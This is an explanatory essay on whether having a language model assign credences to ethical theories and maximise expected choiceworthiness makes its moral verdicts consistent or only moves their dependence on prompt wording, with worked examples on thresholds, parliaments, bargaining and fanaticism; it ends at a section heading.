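# Whether credences over ethical theories only relocate a language model's context-dependence

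## What does reasoning under moral uncertainty involve?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which ethical theory is true, not about the facts of a case. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates the difference with Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know everything about what the money would do and still not know whether she has to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

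Moral uncertainty has become a topic in AI research because people now ask moral questions of language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of human writing to generate text, and the answers can change with how the question is asked. One proposed remedy is to have the model do what MacAskill and his co-authors recommend for people, which is to assign a degree of belief to each of several ethical theories and consider them all when judging a case. Whether this would make a model's ethics more consistent depends largely on whether those degrees of belief stay the same when the prompt changes.

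### Theories, credences and choiceworthiness

Three families of theory dominate the discussion. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one whose consequences are best for well-being, counting everyone's equally. It is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. Deontology starts from rules, such as prohibitions on lying or killing, which do not necessarily take account of the consequences of following them (Szabo and Modgil, *Accounting for Context*, 2025). Virtue ethics focuses on the person acting. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a paper on whether language models apply an ethical stance consistently when prompts vary, defines it as judging an act by how well it fits that person's virtues. Each of the three has many versions.

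MacAskill and his co-authors argue against simply picking one ethical theory, because ethics is hard, equally thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are overconfident about nearly everything. In experiments, subjects who say they are 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. Professional philosophers are also divided. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) cites a survey in which 32% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics.

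A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a person's credences over a full list of rival theories sum to 1. MacAskill and colleagues use these numbers to represent rougher degrees of belief, without assuming that anyone has exact figures in mind. An option's choiceworthiness is a number for how good the option is according to one theory, which they describe as the strength of the reasons for choosing it. A decision rule turns the credences and the theories' evaluations into a verdict, which is a judgement or choice in a particular case.

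### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The rule that MacAskill and his co-authors defend tells a person to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. For an option *a*, that is

EC(*a*) = Σ C(T) × CW_T(*a*)

where the sum runs over the theories T, C(T) is the credence in theory T, and CW_T(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of *a* according to T. It is an ordinary weighted average, with credences for weights.

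Seventeenth-century Catholic theologians argued over whether someone may act on a principle that is only probably right. The question then received little attention until James Hudson took it up in 1989 and Edward Gracely in 1996. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* dates sustained work to Ted Lockhart's 2000 book, and lists Lockhart, Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli among the earlier defenders of averaging rules like this.

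Suppose a language model must say whether to tell a dying patient a comforting lie, and nobody disputes the facts. The lie is 4 units better than the truth under utilitarianism, because it spares distress, and 6 units worse under deontology, because it is a lie. The model has a credence of 0.65 in utilitarianism and 0.35 in deontology.

| Theory | Credence | Lie compared with truth | Credence × rating |
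|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.65 | +4 | +2.6 |
| Deontology | 0.35 | −6 | −2.1 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | | +0.5 |

Lying scores 0.5 higher than telling the truth. Setting the truth at 0 on both theories doesn't change the ranking, which depends only on the differences between options. The result is close even though the model is nearly twice as confident in utilitarianism as in deontology, because deontology assigns a larger difference between the two options.

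The main argument for averaging in this way is that people already do it with other kinds of uncertainty. Someone who does not know whether a pill will cure or kill weighs how much each outcome matters by how likely it is. MacAskill and his co-authors defend assigning probabilities to moral claims against the objection that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary truths. Their example is a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. It is either necessarily true or necessarily false that the digit is a 7, yet a person who has not worked it out should plainly pay up to 10 cents for the bet and no more.

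Averaging also allows hedging. In another of their cases, a doctor, Susan, has to choose between three drugs and thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees does or does not matter morally. Drug A is permissible if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does, drug C is the other way round, and drug B is slightly wrong on either view. If "permissible" counts as 0, "slightly wrong" as −1 and "extremely wrong" as −100, A and C each average −50 and B averages −1. Susan should therefore choose B, although she is certain that it is not the best option. That seems right, and a rule that always sides with one theory or another could not produce this result.

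Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject reasoning under moral uncertainty. They hold that what people ought to do depends on the moral truth and on their evidence about ordinary facts, not on their beliefs about moral theory. Harman argues that otherwise ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing. The usual reply is that nobody has a list of the moral truths to consult, and people have to decide without one.

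### Two rival rules

The simplest alternative, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence and ignore the rest. In the deathbed case this also means telling the lie, because the theory that favours lying has a credence of 0.65 and deontology has 0.35. The result would be the same even if deontology rated the lie 6,000 units worse.

Following the theory with the highest credence also makes the verdict depend on how theories are counted. Suppose the model notices that its utilitarianism was really two slightly different versions, both of which favour the lie, and gives each a credence of 0.325. Deontology, still at 0.35, is now the favourite theory, so the verdict changes to telling the truth, although the model has only relabelled its views. Expected choiceworthiness stays at 0.5 throughout. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended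 the rule in 2014, proposed counting two views as one theory only if they could never disagree about any case. But a person's favourite theory is then likely to hold only a small share of their total credence, perhaps less than 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 because it can also recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative according to every theory the person takes seriously.

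A more elaborate proposal is the moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) sketched informally and Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and then vote. With 65 utilitarians and 35 deontologists, the utilitarians would win every plain majority vote, which is little better than following the favourite theory. So Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will choose the option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

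The pretence matters because it gives a majority a reason to compromise. Suppose there is a third option at the bedside, which is to say nothing false and dwell on comforting truths. Utilitarianism rates this 3 units better than the blunt truth, and deontology rates it half a unit worse. A lottery between the lie and the truth is worth 0.65 × 4 = 2.6 to the utilitarians and 0.65 × −6 = −3.9 to the deontologists, so both do better by agreeing on the third option. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would also pick it, at about 1.8, if someone had included it among the options, but the delegates have a reason to look for it.

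Different rules can give different verdicts from the same credences. Newberry and Ord describe a diner, Kira, who has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare and divides the rest among three views that all object to pork. If she follows her favourite theory, she orders the pork pie, but under either of the other two rules she would probably order the lentil curry. In pairwise votes, the parliament can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, a weakness it shares with real voting. The rules also differ in how sharply their verdicts change when credences shift.

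### The problem of comparing units

Adding 2.6 to −2.1 in the deathbed case assumes that one unit on utilitarianism's scale is worth one unit on deontology's, and it is hard to see what could make that true. If we double every deontological number, deontology still ranks all the options as before, but the lie now scores −12, its expected choiceworthiness becomes 2.6 − 4.2 = −1.6, and telling the truth comes out ahead. Gracely and Brian Hedden conclude that no fact determines how the units compare and that averaging across theories is therefore hopeless. Others compare theories through the values they share. If two theories agree about the value of human welfare and disagree only about whether beauty also has value, welfare can serve as a common unit, though this does little to help compare utilitarianism with Kantian ethics. Another approach rescales the theories statistically to give each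 equal influence, for example by giving their ratings the same variance over all possible options, but there are infinitely many possible options and no obvious way to weight them. Some theories are also hard to express in numbers at all. Kantian ethics, for example, sorts acts into permitted and forbidden without claiming that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

MacAskill and colleagues take a middle position, on which some comparisons between theories are obvious, some are perhaps impossible, and equal variance is the fallback. This is reasonable, but the result still depends heavily on whoever sets the scale. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two burning rooms. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, under which the left room scores −1 and the right room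 −2, and 0.01 in a deontological theory, under which they score −10,000 and −1,000. The averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right because of a theory in which it has almost no credence. The figures 4 and −6 in the comforting-lie example simply assume a common scale.

### Prompts, personas and mixed training data

A language model produces its answer a small piece of text at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. That text usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or the company deploying the model that the user may never see. These instructions may assign the model a persona, such as a hospice chaplain or a blunt consultant. The earlier turns of the conversation and the latest question come next, with the wording and order of options the user happened to choose. The model receives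 morally relevant facts, such as a patient's diagnosis, in the same text as incidental details of phrasing, and any part of that text can affect its verdict.

The ethical views that a prompt can elicit from a language model depend on the model's training. The people who wrote the training text include utilitarians, Kantians, adherents of every major religion and many who never thought about ethical theory, and learning to predict their writing doesn't force their outlooks into one coherent view. Models do pick up leanings, however. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 0.586 for virtue ethics on moral dilemmas and 0.207 each for utilitarianism and deontology, and suggests patterns in the training text as a possible cause. Further training that rewarded utilitarian reasoning easily overturned this leaning, reducing the scores for deontology and virtue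 ethics to 0.014 and 0.022.

Explicit moral uncertainty appeals to people who worry about this mixture because it could unify the outlooks without discarding most of them. The model would give each of several theories a stated weight, and apply the same weights and the same rule to every case. The philosopher Kyle Bogosian made an early argument for building machines this way in 2017. Takeshita and colleagues summarise two of his reasons: disagreement over ethics makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and with so many theories in contention, any single one is unlikely to be right. Szabo and colleagues add that the public may not accept a machine that acts on one contested theory. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports experiments in which models resolved contested trade-offs in organ-allocation dilemmas more rigidly than people do, and argues that models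 should express moral uncertainty where people have it. Some developers also ask models to hold ethical uncertainty in their published behaviour guides.

Researchers have built a few such systems. Takeshita and co-authors trained three copies of a small language model on examples of utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical judgement, and combined their outputs by expected choiceworthiness with equal credences. The combined judgements agreed to some extent with common-sense morality, though non-specialists had written the examples and the "utilitarian" ones considered the well-being of only one person. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposed a moral parliament with language models as the delegates. In a test of its scoring stage, error was 57.3% lower than with a single model, but only the delegates had worked examples in their prompts, which may explain part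 of the difference.

MacAskill et al. use "credence" to mean one thinker's degree of belief in a theory. Szabo and Modgil mostly use it to mean the share of a population that supports the theory, which a survey can estimate and a designer can write into a program. Takeshita et al. did roughly that, taking their equal weights from the survey of philosophers. Unless someone supplies such a figure, a language model reasoning under moral uncertainty in the middle of a conversation has to produce the 0.65 and the 0.35 itself, from the same prompt that describes the patient.

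## Why might credences only move the inconsistency?

Suppose a user rewords the deathbed question without adding any facts, and the model's credence in utilitarianism falls from 0.65 to 0.55. The expected choiceworthiness of the lie then falls from +0.5 to 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 6 = −0.5, so the model switches from recommending the lie to recommending the truth. It has followed its decision rule correctly both times. The wording still affects the verdict, but through the credences rather than directly, so the context-dependence has only been relocated.

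Nobody seems to have published a full argument that credences would only move the inconsistency. The argument below is a reconstruction based on work that comes close to making it.

### The argument step by step

1. A decision rule cannot give a verdict until it has credences to work with.
2. Unless somebody else supplies them, the model produces its credences from the prompt, just as it produces its verdicts.
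3. Credences that a model produces in this way may vary when the context changes, even if the change gives no reason to think any theory more or less likely to be true.
4. If the credences vary enough, the decision rule gives a different verdict.
5. So the model's verdicts may still vary with the context for no good reason.

Premises 1 and 4 don't need an experiment, although the size of the change needed to flip a verdict differs from case to case. Premise 2 depends on how the model is set up, and a developer could make it false by writing fixed credences into the program. Premise 3 is the empirical one. Wording can change a model's verdicts, and the same process produces its credences, so wording can plausibly change those too. This doesn't prove the premise, because the same process also produces the model's answer when it is asked for the capital of France, and rewording that question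 hardly ever changes the answer.

The argument supports its boldest conclusion, that explicit moral uncertainty achieves nothing, much less well than it supports more modest ones. The bold conclusion needs all four premises and a much stronger version of premise 3, in which credences vary so much that the calculated verdicts change at least as often as the direct ones did. That stronger premise is an empirical claim and could easily be false. Even if it were true, the calculation could help show why a verdict changed. When a model simply switches from recommending the lie to recommending the truth, it is hard to tell why. If it shows its credence falling from 0.65 to 0.55 while its ratings of the options stay the same, readers can trace the switch to the credence, provided that the model really does reach its verdict from the numbers it shows.

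A more careful conclusion is that nobody has shown that using credences helps until they prove steadier than direct verdicts. This conclusion also needs all four premises, but premise 3 only as a serious possibility. It is a claim about the available evidence, so a good experiment could overturn it. The experimenter would take pairs of prompts that differ only in wording and count how often the direct verdict changes within a pair, and how often the verdict calculated from the model's credences does. Comparing the credences themselves with direct verdicts would not work, because credences change by degrees and verdicts do not.

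The most modest conclusion is that a model's credences need a consistency test of their own. Premises 1 and 2 establish this once we add that a test of verdicts can miss a shift in credences. For example, if the credence in utilitarianism rises from 0.65 to 0.9, the model still recommends the comforting lie. But in another case, where utilitarianism again favours lying by 4 units and deontology opposes it by 12, the same shift raises the lie's expected value from −1.6 to +2.4 and reverses the verdict. Even if models turned out to have very steady credences, somebody would have to run the test to find that out.

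All of this assumes that a model's moral views should be consistent. In *Position*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six kinds of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified and even desirable. On their view, a model may be inconsistent when it has recognisable moral or contextual reasons and makes them transparent. This is a fair objection to treating every change of verdict as a fault, but it does not affect the relocation argument, because a mere paraphrase gives the model no such reason.

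### Would credences be steadier than verdicts?

The best reason to expect steadier credences is that a question about a theory contains fewer details that could sway the answer. "How likely is utilitarianism to be true?" mentions no patient, no anxious family and no pair of options in a particular order. A model has also probably read a great deal about utilitarianism, but may have read nothing about a case similar to the one it is judging. However, the advantage of having fewer details largely depends on asking the question in a separate prompt. If the model has to state its credences in the middle of a conversation, the prompt already contains the patient, the family and any persona.

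The best reason to expect credences only to move the inconsistency is that the facts of a case don't determine what the credences should be. A verdict about the patient has to fit the diagnosis and what the patient has asked to know, but these facts don't determine whether a model's credence in utilitarianism should be 0.65 or 0.55. Human philosophers face the same difficulty. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli asks what could make the probability of utilitarianism exactly 35%, and replies first that nobody has to be so precise. But imprecision doesn't remove the problem. If the model gives a range of 0.55 to 0.75, the lie scores anywhere from −0.5 to +1.5, and the ends of the credence range may also change with the prompt.

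Sepielli thinks a better answer would explain why moral claims have the probabilities they do. Philosophers tend to find simpler theories more plausible, other things being equal. If they are right to, simplicity is a reason to give utilitarianism more credence, but it doesn't determine how much more. With a coin toss, people can say which facts the probability is based on and which facts they can't access, such as the coin's microscopic structure. That distinction is harder to make in ethics if people can discover every basic moral truth by reflection alone.

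Sepielli also holds that a credence should be well-grounded, and rejects the view that it is just someone's level of confidence and need not answer to anything else. That view would excuse a Nazi for being very confident in Nazi morality, which is absurd. If Sepielli is right, a model whose credence moves from 0.65 to 0.55 because of a paraphrase has made a mistake at least once, even if nobody can say which figure was wrong.

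A short question contains little that could influence the credence a model reports, but if nothing constrains that credence, even a slight influence may change it a lot. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

Changing credences could also produce a kind of inconsistency that fixed credences rule out. Szabo and Modgil argue that an artificial agent should deliberately adjust its credences to its circumstances, and even use different credences for the options it is comparing. In one of their examples, a firefighting robot can save either scarce insulin in the left room or a patient in the right room. It divides its credence between two forms of utilitarianism. Under act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, left scores 1 and right scores 0. Under two-level utilitarianism, where an agent normally follows rules and calculates consequences only when the rules don't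 settle the choice, left scores 4 and right scores 3. The robot's credence in act utilitarianism is 0.6 when it evaluates the left room and 0.13 when it evaluates the right, so the credence-weighted average is 2.2 for left and 2.61 for right. The robot therefore goes right, even though left scores higher under both theories.

Averaging with one set of credences could never produce this reversal. Szabo and Modgil defend it by arguing that the robot has reasons to trust a theory more about one option than about another. A language model that rated each option in a separate prompt could produce the same reversal because its credences drifted by accident between prompts, and that defence would not apply.

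### The rest of the calculation

Even if a model's credences stayed fixed, its verdicts could still change, because they depend on other inputs too. One is the choiceworthiness ratings, and Szabo and Modgil don't settle where these come from. Doubling deontology's ratings reverses the verdict in the deathbed case, and rewording the prompt could change those ratings while the credences stay the same.

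A rule for setting the scale may not help. Ted Lockhart proposed that, in each situation, every theory's best option should get the same top score and its worst option the same bottom score. If the only options are the lie and the truth, each theory gives 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other, so the lie wins by 0.65 to 0.35. Suppose the prompt also mentions walking out without a word, which utilitarianism rates 16 units below the truth and deontology rates level with the truth. Walking out is now utilitarianism's worst option and scores 0, which raises the truth's score under utilitarianism from 0 to 0.8. The truth now averages 0.87 and the lie 0.65. Mentioning walking out has reversed the order of the other two options, even though walking out itself comes last.

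Sepielli objects to comparing theories by a rule imposed from outside, because the right choice then depends partly on which rule someone picked, which seems irrelevant. He would rather derive the comparison from the theories themselves, though he concedes that his own earlier attempt fails.

A model can also be inconsistent in how it applies a theory to a case. The small open models in *Incoherent by Design?* contradicted themselves at rates of up to 78% across reframed versions of a scenario, even though the prompts kept to a single ethical theory.

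The verdict also depends on which theories the model considers. If one prompt leads it to include virtue ethics and another does not, the model may give virtue ethics a credence of 0.2 under the first prompt and reduce its credences in utilitarianism and deontology proportionally, to 0.52 and 0.28. Suppose virtue ethics rates the comforting lie 3 units worse than the truth. The lie's score is then 2.08 − 1.68 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the verdict changes even though the ratio of the model's credences in utilitarianism and deontology stays the same.

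Finally, the model may not use the same decision rule each time. At a credence of 0.55 in utilitarianism, My Favourite Theory recommends the lie, while maximising expected choiceworthiness recommends the truth. A model that switches between these rules will be inconsistent even if its credences stay the same.

### Does a higher level help?

A model might treat its shaky credences, or its choice of decision rule, as one more thing to be uncertain about, and reason about that at a higher level. In philosophy this leads to a well-known regress, which MacAskill and colleagues describe in levels. At level 1 a person is uncertain about morality, at level 2 about how to deal with that uncertainty, at level 3 about how to deal with the uncertainty at level 2, and so on. Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* explains why this seems to be a problem. If a rule applies only to people who believe in it, and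 someone has doubts at every level, no rule at any level can guide that person's choice.

MacAskill and his co-authors reply that the regress may never start. Perhaps a person can be uncertain at any given level, but it doesn't follow that anyone could be uncertain at every level at once. Human beings almost certainly can't, since even level 4 is hard to understand. They sketch a procedure in which a person goes up until they reach a level at which they are not uncertain, then follows the theory they find there. Someone who has never considered a level counts as not uncertain about it. They admit that the procedure doesn't work for an agent who doubts at every level, and that it doesn't let people act on a theory they have considered and find only probable.

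They add that every view must include a rule that applies whatever people believe about it. Even a rule that people may handle moral uncertainty however they like would apply to someone who rejected it. Tarsney agrees, and gives this status to the enkratic principle, which is roughly that people should act in line with their beliefs about what they ought to do.

The economist Philip Trammell has shown that an agent can sometimes reach a definite answer without being certain of any decision rule. For example, suppose an option scores 1 on one theory and 0 on another, and the agent gives each theory equal credence. The agent is also evenly split between two decision rules. One takes the average, 0.5, and the other goes halfway from the average to the worst score, giving 0.25. Applying both rules to 0.5 and 0.25 gives 0.375 and 0.3125, and applying them again gives about 0.344 and 0.328. With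 further repetition, both figures approach 1/3, which Trammell takes as the option's value for that agent.

His proof assumes that there are finitely many rules, that each gives an answer in every case and responds smoothly to small changes, and that the correct rule is the same at every level. It also assumes the agent accepts that, where the rules disagree, the right value lies strictly between their extremes. A rule that uses only the worst score violates this last condition, and a credence of 1% in it at every level eventually lowers the option's value to the worst score.

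These replies are all about doubt, which is different from instability. A model that gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.65 in every conversation is in doubt but stable. If it is instead certain of utilitarianism in one conversation and of deontology in the next, it is unstable even though it has no doubt in either. Going up a level doesn't help such a model, because it has no uncertainty to resolve.

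Where there is doubt, credences at the higher levels can also depend on the prompt. Suppose a new wording leads Trammell's agent to give the averaging rule a credence of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The figures still converge, but to 5/12 instead of 1/3, so a rival option with a guaranteed score of 0.4 would win under the old wording but lose under the new one. The recipe from MacAskill and colleagues has a similar weakness. A model that takes expected choiceworthiness for granted will follow it, but if a user mentions My Favourite Theory, the model may start to doubt which rule is right and go up a level.

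A decision rule works better if it applies regardless of what the agent believes. If a developer builds one such rule into the program that does the calculation, no prompt can change it. But the rule still takes the model's credences as input, and someone would have to hold those constant too.

That passes the problem to the designers. In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) argues that they face a regress of their own, because they disagree about which moral decisions a system should make and which methods would produce them, and they ought to avoid arbitrary choices. Robinson finds the existing proposals for where to stop either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and offers a new strategy. Arbitrariness matters less if the aim is only consistency. A designer who chose credences of 0.65 and 0.35 and a single decision rule without a very good reason would still have removed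 the prompt's influence over all three.

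## How far do verdicts move when credences move?

In the deathbed case, let *u* be the model's credence in utilitarianism, which leaves 1 − *u* for deontology. With the lie still rated +4 and −6 against the truth, its expected choiceworthiness is

4*u* − 6(1 − *u*) = 10*u* − 6

The verdict favors lying when 10*u* exceeds 6, so when *u* is above 0.6. This is the threshold credence, the credence in a theory at which the verdict in a given case flips. A fall from 0.65 to 0.55 crosses the threshold, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.65 does not, even though it is three times as large.

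The same steps work whenever two theories disagree about which of two options is better. If utilitarianism favours one option by *g* units and deontology favours the other by *h*, utilitarianism's option wins when *ug* is greater than (1 − *u*)*h*, so the threshold for *u* is *h*/(*g* + *h*).

| Utilitarianism's gap (*g*) | Deontology's gap (*h*) | Threshold | Change in *u* | Lead of utilitarianism's option | Verdict |
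|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.65 to 0.55 | +0.5 to −0.5 | Flips |
| 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.65 to 0.55 | +4.5 to +3.5 | Stays |
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.985 to 0.995 | −0.5 to +0.5 | Flips |

Averaging can pass a shift in credence on to the verdict, absorb it or amplify it, depending on the stakes. A fall of ten percentage points leaves the verdict unchanged when the gaps are 8 and 2, but a rise of one point reverses it when they are 1 and 99.

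The one-point change is bigger than it looks, though. It cuts the credence in deontology from 0.015 to 0.005 and raises the odds on utilitarianism from about 66:1 to 199:1, whereas the fall from 0.65 to 0.55 only lowers them from about 1.9:1 to 1.2:1. Still, a language model may not be able to express such fine differences. If it rounds its credences to the nearest 0.05, it can only report 0.95 or 1 in this region, and these give opposite verdicts.

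The verdict also depends on the scale of the ratings. Doubling deontology's ratings in the bedside case raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.75. The model then recommends telling the truth at credences of both 0.65 and 0.55, so the rewording no longer changes the verdict.

Over a large set of cases, the effect of a shift in credence depends on where the thresholds at which verdicts flip lie. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.1 flips about one disputed case in ten. If half of them lie between 0.55 and 0.65, a fall from 0.65 to 0.55 flips half the cases. The same model can therefore look steady or erratic depending on which dilemmas the test's designers chose.

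### Following the favourite theory, or drawing lots

My Favourite Theory ignores how much better one option is than another on each theory, so with two theories the threshold is 0.5 in every disputed case. A fall in credence from 0.65 to 0.55 changes no verdicts, but a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 changes every disputed one. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a person has 51% credence in a theory on which option A is permissible and option B is slightly wrong, and 49% credence in a theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. The rule recommends A, but a shift of two percentage points would make it recommend B.

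They also describe John, who is split evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either view when they tie, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version of the rule prevents this by requiring him, in a tie, to follow the theory he has not violated most recently. That handles exact ties, but if John's credence in the pro-life view fell from 0.51 to 0.49 overnight, he would do the same two things, and the amended rule would permit both.

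A close relative, My Favourite Option, picks the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord apply it to Kira's dinner. The pork pie has a 40% chance of being permissible, and the linguine with clams, which two of her views permit, has 50%, so she orders the linguine. Moving six points of credence from the view that counts only vertebrates' welfare to the one that counts only humans' would put the pie ahead by 46% to 44%, because each point moved takes one from the linguine and adds one to the pie.

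Some versions of averaging behave like My Favourite Theory when there are only two options. Lockhart's rule gives every theory the same top and bottom scores, which makes every gap between the two options equal and every threshold 0.5. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, points out that giving the theories equal variance over the available options has the same effect. Both kinds of rescaling remove the differences between thresholds that kept verdicts from all flipping at the same credence.

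A lottery weighted by credence avoids sudden jumps. It picks the lie with a probability of 0.65 before the rewording and 0.55 after, so that probability changes by exactly as much as the credence, whatever the stakes. But it can also give different verdicts when nothing has changed. Two separate draws at a credence of 0.65 disagree 45.5% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). If one draw is at 0.65 and the other at 0.55, they disagree 48.5% of the time, so the rewording adds only three percentage points.

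A developer could remove the noise by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for each case and keeping it. The model would choose the lie whenever the credence was above that number. The rewording would then flip the verdict only if the number lay between 0.55 and 0.65, which has a probability of 0.1. But the number is again a threshold, and it is set at random, regardless of what is at stake.

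Money is easier to divide than a verdict. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss splitting donations among charities in proportion to credence in the theories that recommend them, and report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. If a donor with £1,000 to split between two charities lowered their credence in one theory from 0.65 to 0.55, £100 would move to the other charity. Averaging could move the whole £1,000, because it gives everything to the charity with the higher score if each extra pound does as much good as the last. The model at the bedside can't divide its choice this way, because it must either lie or not.

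### Parliaments and bargains

If the only options are to lie or tell the truth, delegates to a moral parliament have nothing to offer each other, and the verdict flips at a credence of 0.5, as it does under My Favourite Theory. This result changes if they can compromise on telling comforting truths.

At a credence of *u* in utilitarianism, the delegates expect a lottery between the lie and the truth that is worth 4*u* to the utilitarians and −6*u* to the deontologists. The compromise is worth 3 to the utilitarians and −0.5 to the deontologists. The utilitarians prefer the compromise to the lottery if *u* is below 0.75, and the deontologists prefer it if *u* is above about 0.08. If the delegates strike every bargain that suits both sides, the verdict stays the same throughout that range, so a fall in *u* from 0.65 to 0.55 doesn't change it.

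*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) drops the voting and treats the theories purely as bargainers. It uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from economics that starts from a disagreement point, which represents what each theory would get if the bargaining failed. For each option or lottery over options, the formula raises each theory's gain over that point to the power of the credence in that theory, then multiplies the results. It selects the option or lottery with the highest product.

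Suppose that failure to agree would give each theory its worst available result. At a credence of 0.65, the lie and the truth both score 0, since each leaves one theory with no gain. A lottery that picks the lie 65% of the time scores about 2.4, the best result available without a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two options and this disagreement point, the formula always picks the lottery weighted by credence. The compromise scores 3^0.65 × 5.5^0.35, or about 3.7, which is higher than any of these. It still scores highest at credences between about 0.08 and 0.75, the same range as in the parliament.

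Averaging also benefits from a compromise. Once comforting truths are among the options, maximising expected choiceworthiness selects them at any credence from about 0.14 to 0.85. In this example, adding a good third option stabilises the verdict more than changing the decision rule does. The rules still differ at the edge of the range, as an abstract case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows. Each of two theories assigns 1 to its own top option, 0 to the other theory's top option and 0.7 to a compromise. The bargaining formula picks the compromise at any credence from 0.3 to 0.7, and so does averaging if the units are comparable. Just above 0.7, averaging switches entirely to the top option of the theory with the higher credence. The bargaining formula shifts gradually, and at 0.8 it gives that option a one-third chance and the compromise a two-thirds chance.

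Bargaining verdicts, however, can depend on whether decisions are taken separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory that puts most weight on the donation and a common-sense theory that puts most weight on the killing. Under the bargaining formula, she should toss a coin for each decision if she takes them separately. If she takes them together, she should fund the work on extinction and let the two die, which follows each theory on the decision it treats as more important. A language model using this formula could therefore give different verdicts depending on whether a user put both questions in one message, even if its credences stayed the same. Greaves and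 Cotton-Barratt call this dependence problematic, and tentatively judge their approach inferior to at least one version of averaging.

### Tiny credences and huge stakes

Some thresholds are so close to 0 or 1 that ordinary shifts in credence never reach them. The firefighting robot that Szabo and colleagues describe went to the right-hand room because of deontology, a theory in which it had a credence of 0.01. Utilitarianism favoured the left-hand room by 1 unit and deontology favoured the right-hand room by 9,000, so the threshold credence in utilitarianism is 9,000/9,001, or about 0.9999. The robot would go left only if its credence in deontology fell below about 1 in 9,000.

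Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory with very little credence and very high stakes dominates a decision. Szabo and colleagues call a decision rule *k*-fanatical if, whatever the options and whatever theories the agent already holds, someone could add theories with a combined credence of at most *k* that override the original theories and determine the ranking of the options by themselves. The definition deliberately excludes tie-breaking, because it is not objectionable for a theory with a credence of 0.01 to decide between two evenly matched rivals.

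They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical for every *k* below 0.5, however small, and call this extreme form Pascalian, after Pascal's wager. This happens because a theory with credence *k* determines the verdict once its gap is more than (1 − *k*)/*k* times the opposing gap, and the rule doesn't limit how large a gap a theory can assign. For a credence of one in a million, the gap must be about a million times as large as the opposing one.

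Fanaticism makes the robot's verdict insensitive to most changes in credence. The robot goes right at any credence in utilitarianism from 0 to 0.9998, so a rewording that lowered that credence from 0.99 to 0.6 would not change the verdict, and a tester who only counted flips would find the robot perfectly consistent. But the verdict does depend on whether the robot considers the high-stakes theory at all. If one prompt leads it to give that theory a credence of 0.001 and another leads it to leave the theory out, it goes right under the first prompt and left under the second.

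One of the two remedies Szabo and colleagues propose is a trimmed average. For each option, it lists the theories' ratings from lowest to highest, discards theories from the bottom as long as their combined credence is no more than a chosen limit, does the same from the top, and averages the rest. With a limit of 0.1 and a credence of 0.1 in deontology, the robot discards deontology and goes left. If that credence rises to 0.11, the average includes the deontological ratings in full. The left room then scores about −1,101 and the right about −112, so the robot goes right. Trimming has moved the threshold from 0.9999 to 0.9, where a model's credences may be more likely to cross it.

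The other remedy takes the median rating of each option, weighted by credence, and Szabo and colleagues prove that this is never fanatical. With two theories, though, the median is the rating from whichever theory has more than half the credence, so all the thresholds return to 0.5. They concede that ignoring every other theory, however high its stakes, may be a serious drawback, and they lean towards moderate trimming.

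Capping the ratings is a cruder defence. In the language-model parliament designed by Ouwerx and colleagues, each delegate scores an answer between 0 and 1, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. Despite the name, this final step is a form of averaging. A theory with a credence of 0.01 can change the difference between two answers by at most 0.01, so it can change the winner only when the other theories are almost balanced. The drawback is that a deontologist delegate that gives a broken promise 0 can't score torture any lower.

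### Verdicts on which every theory agrees

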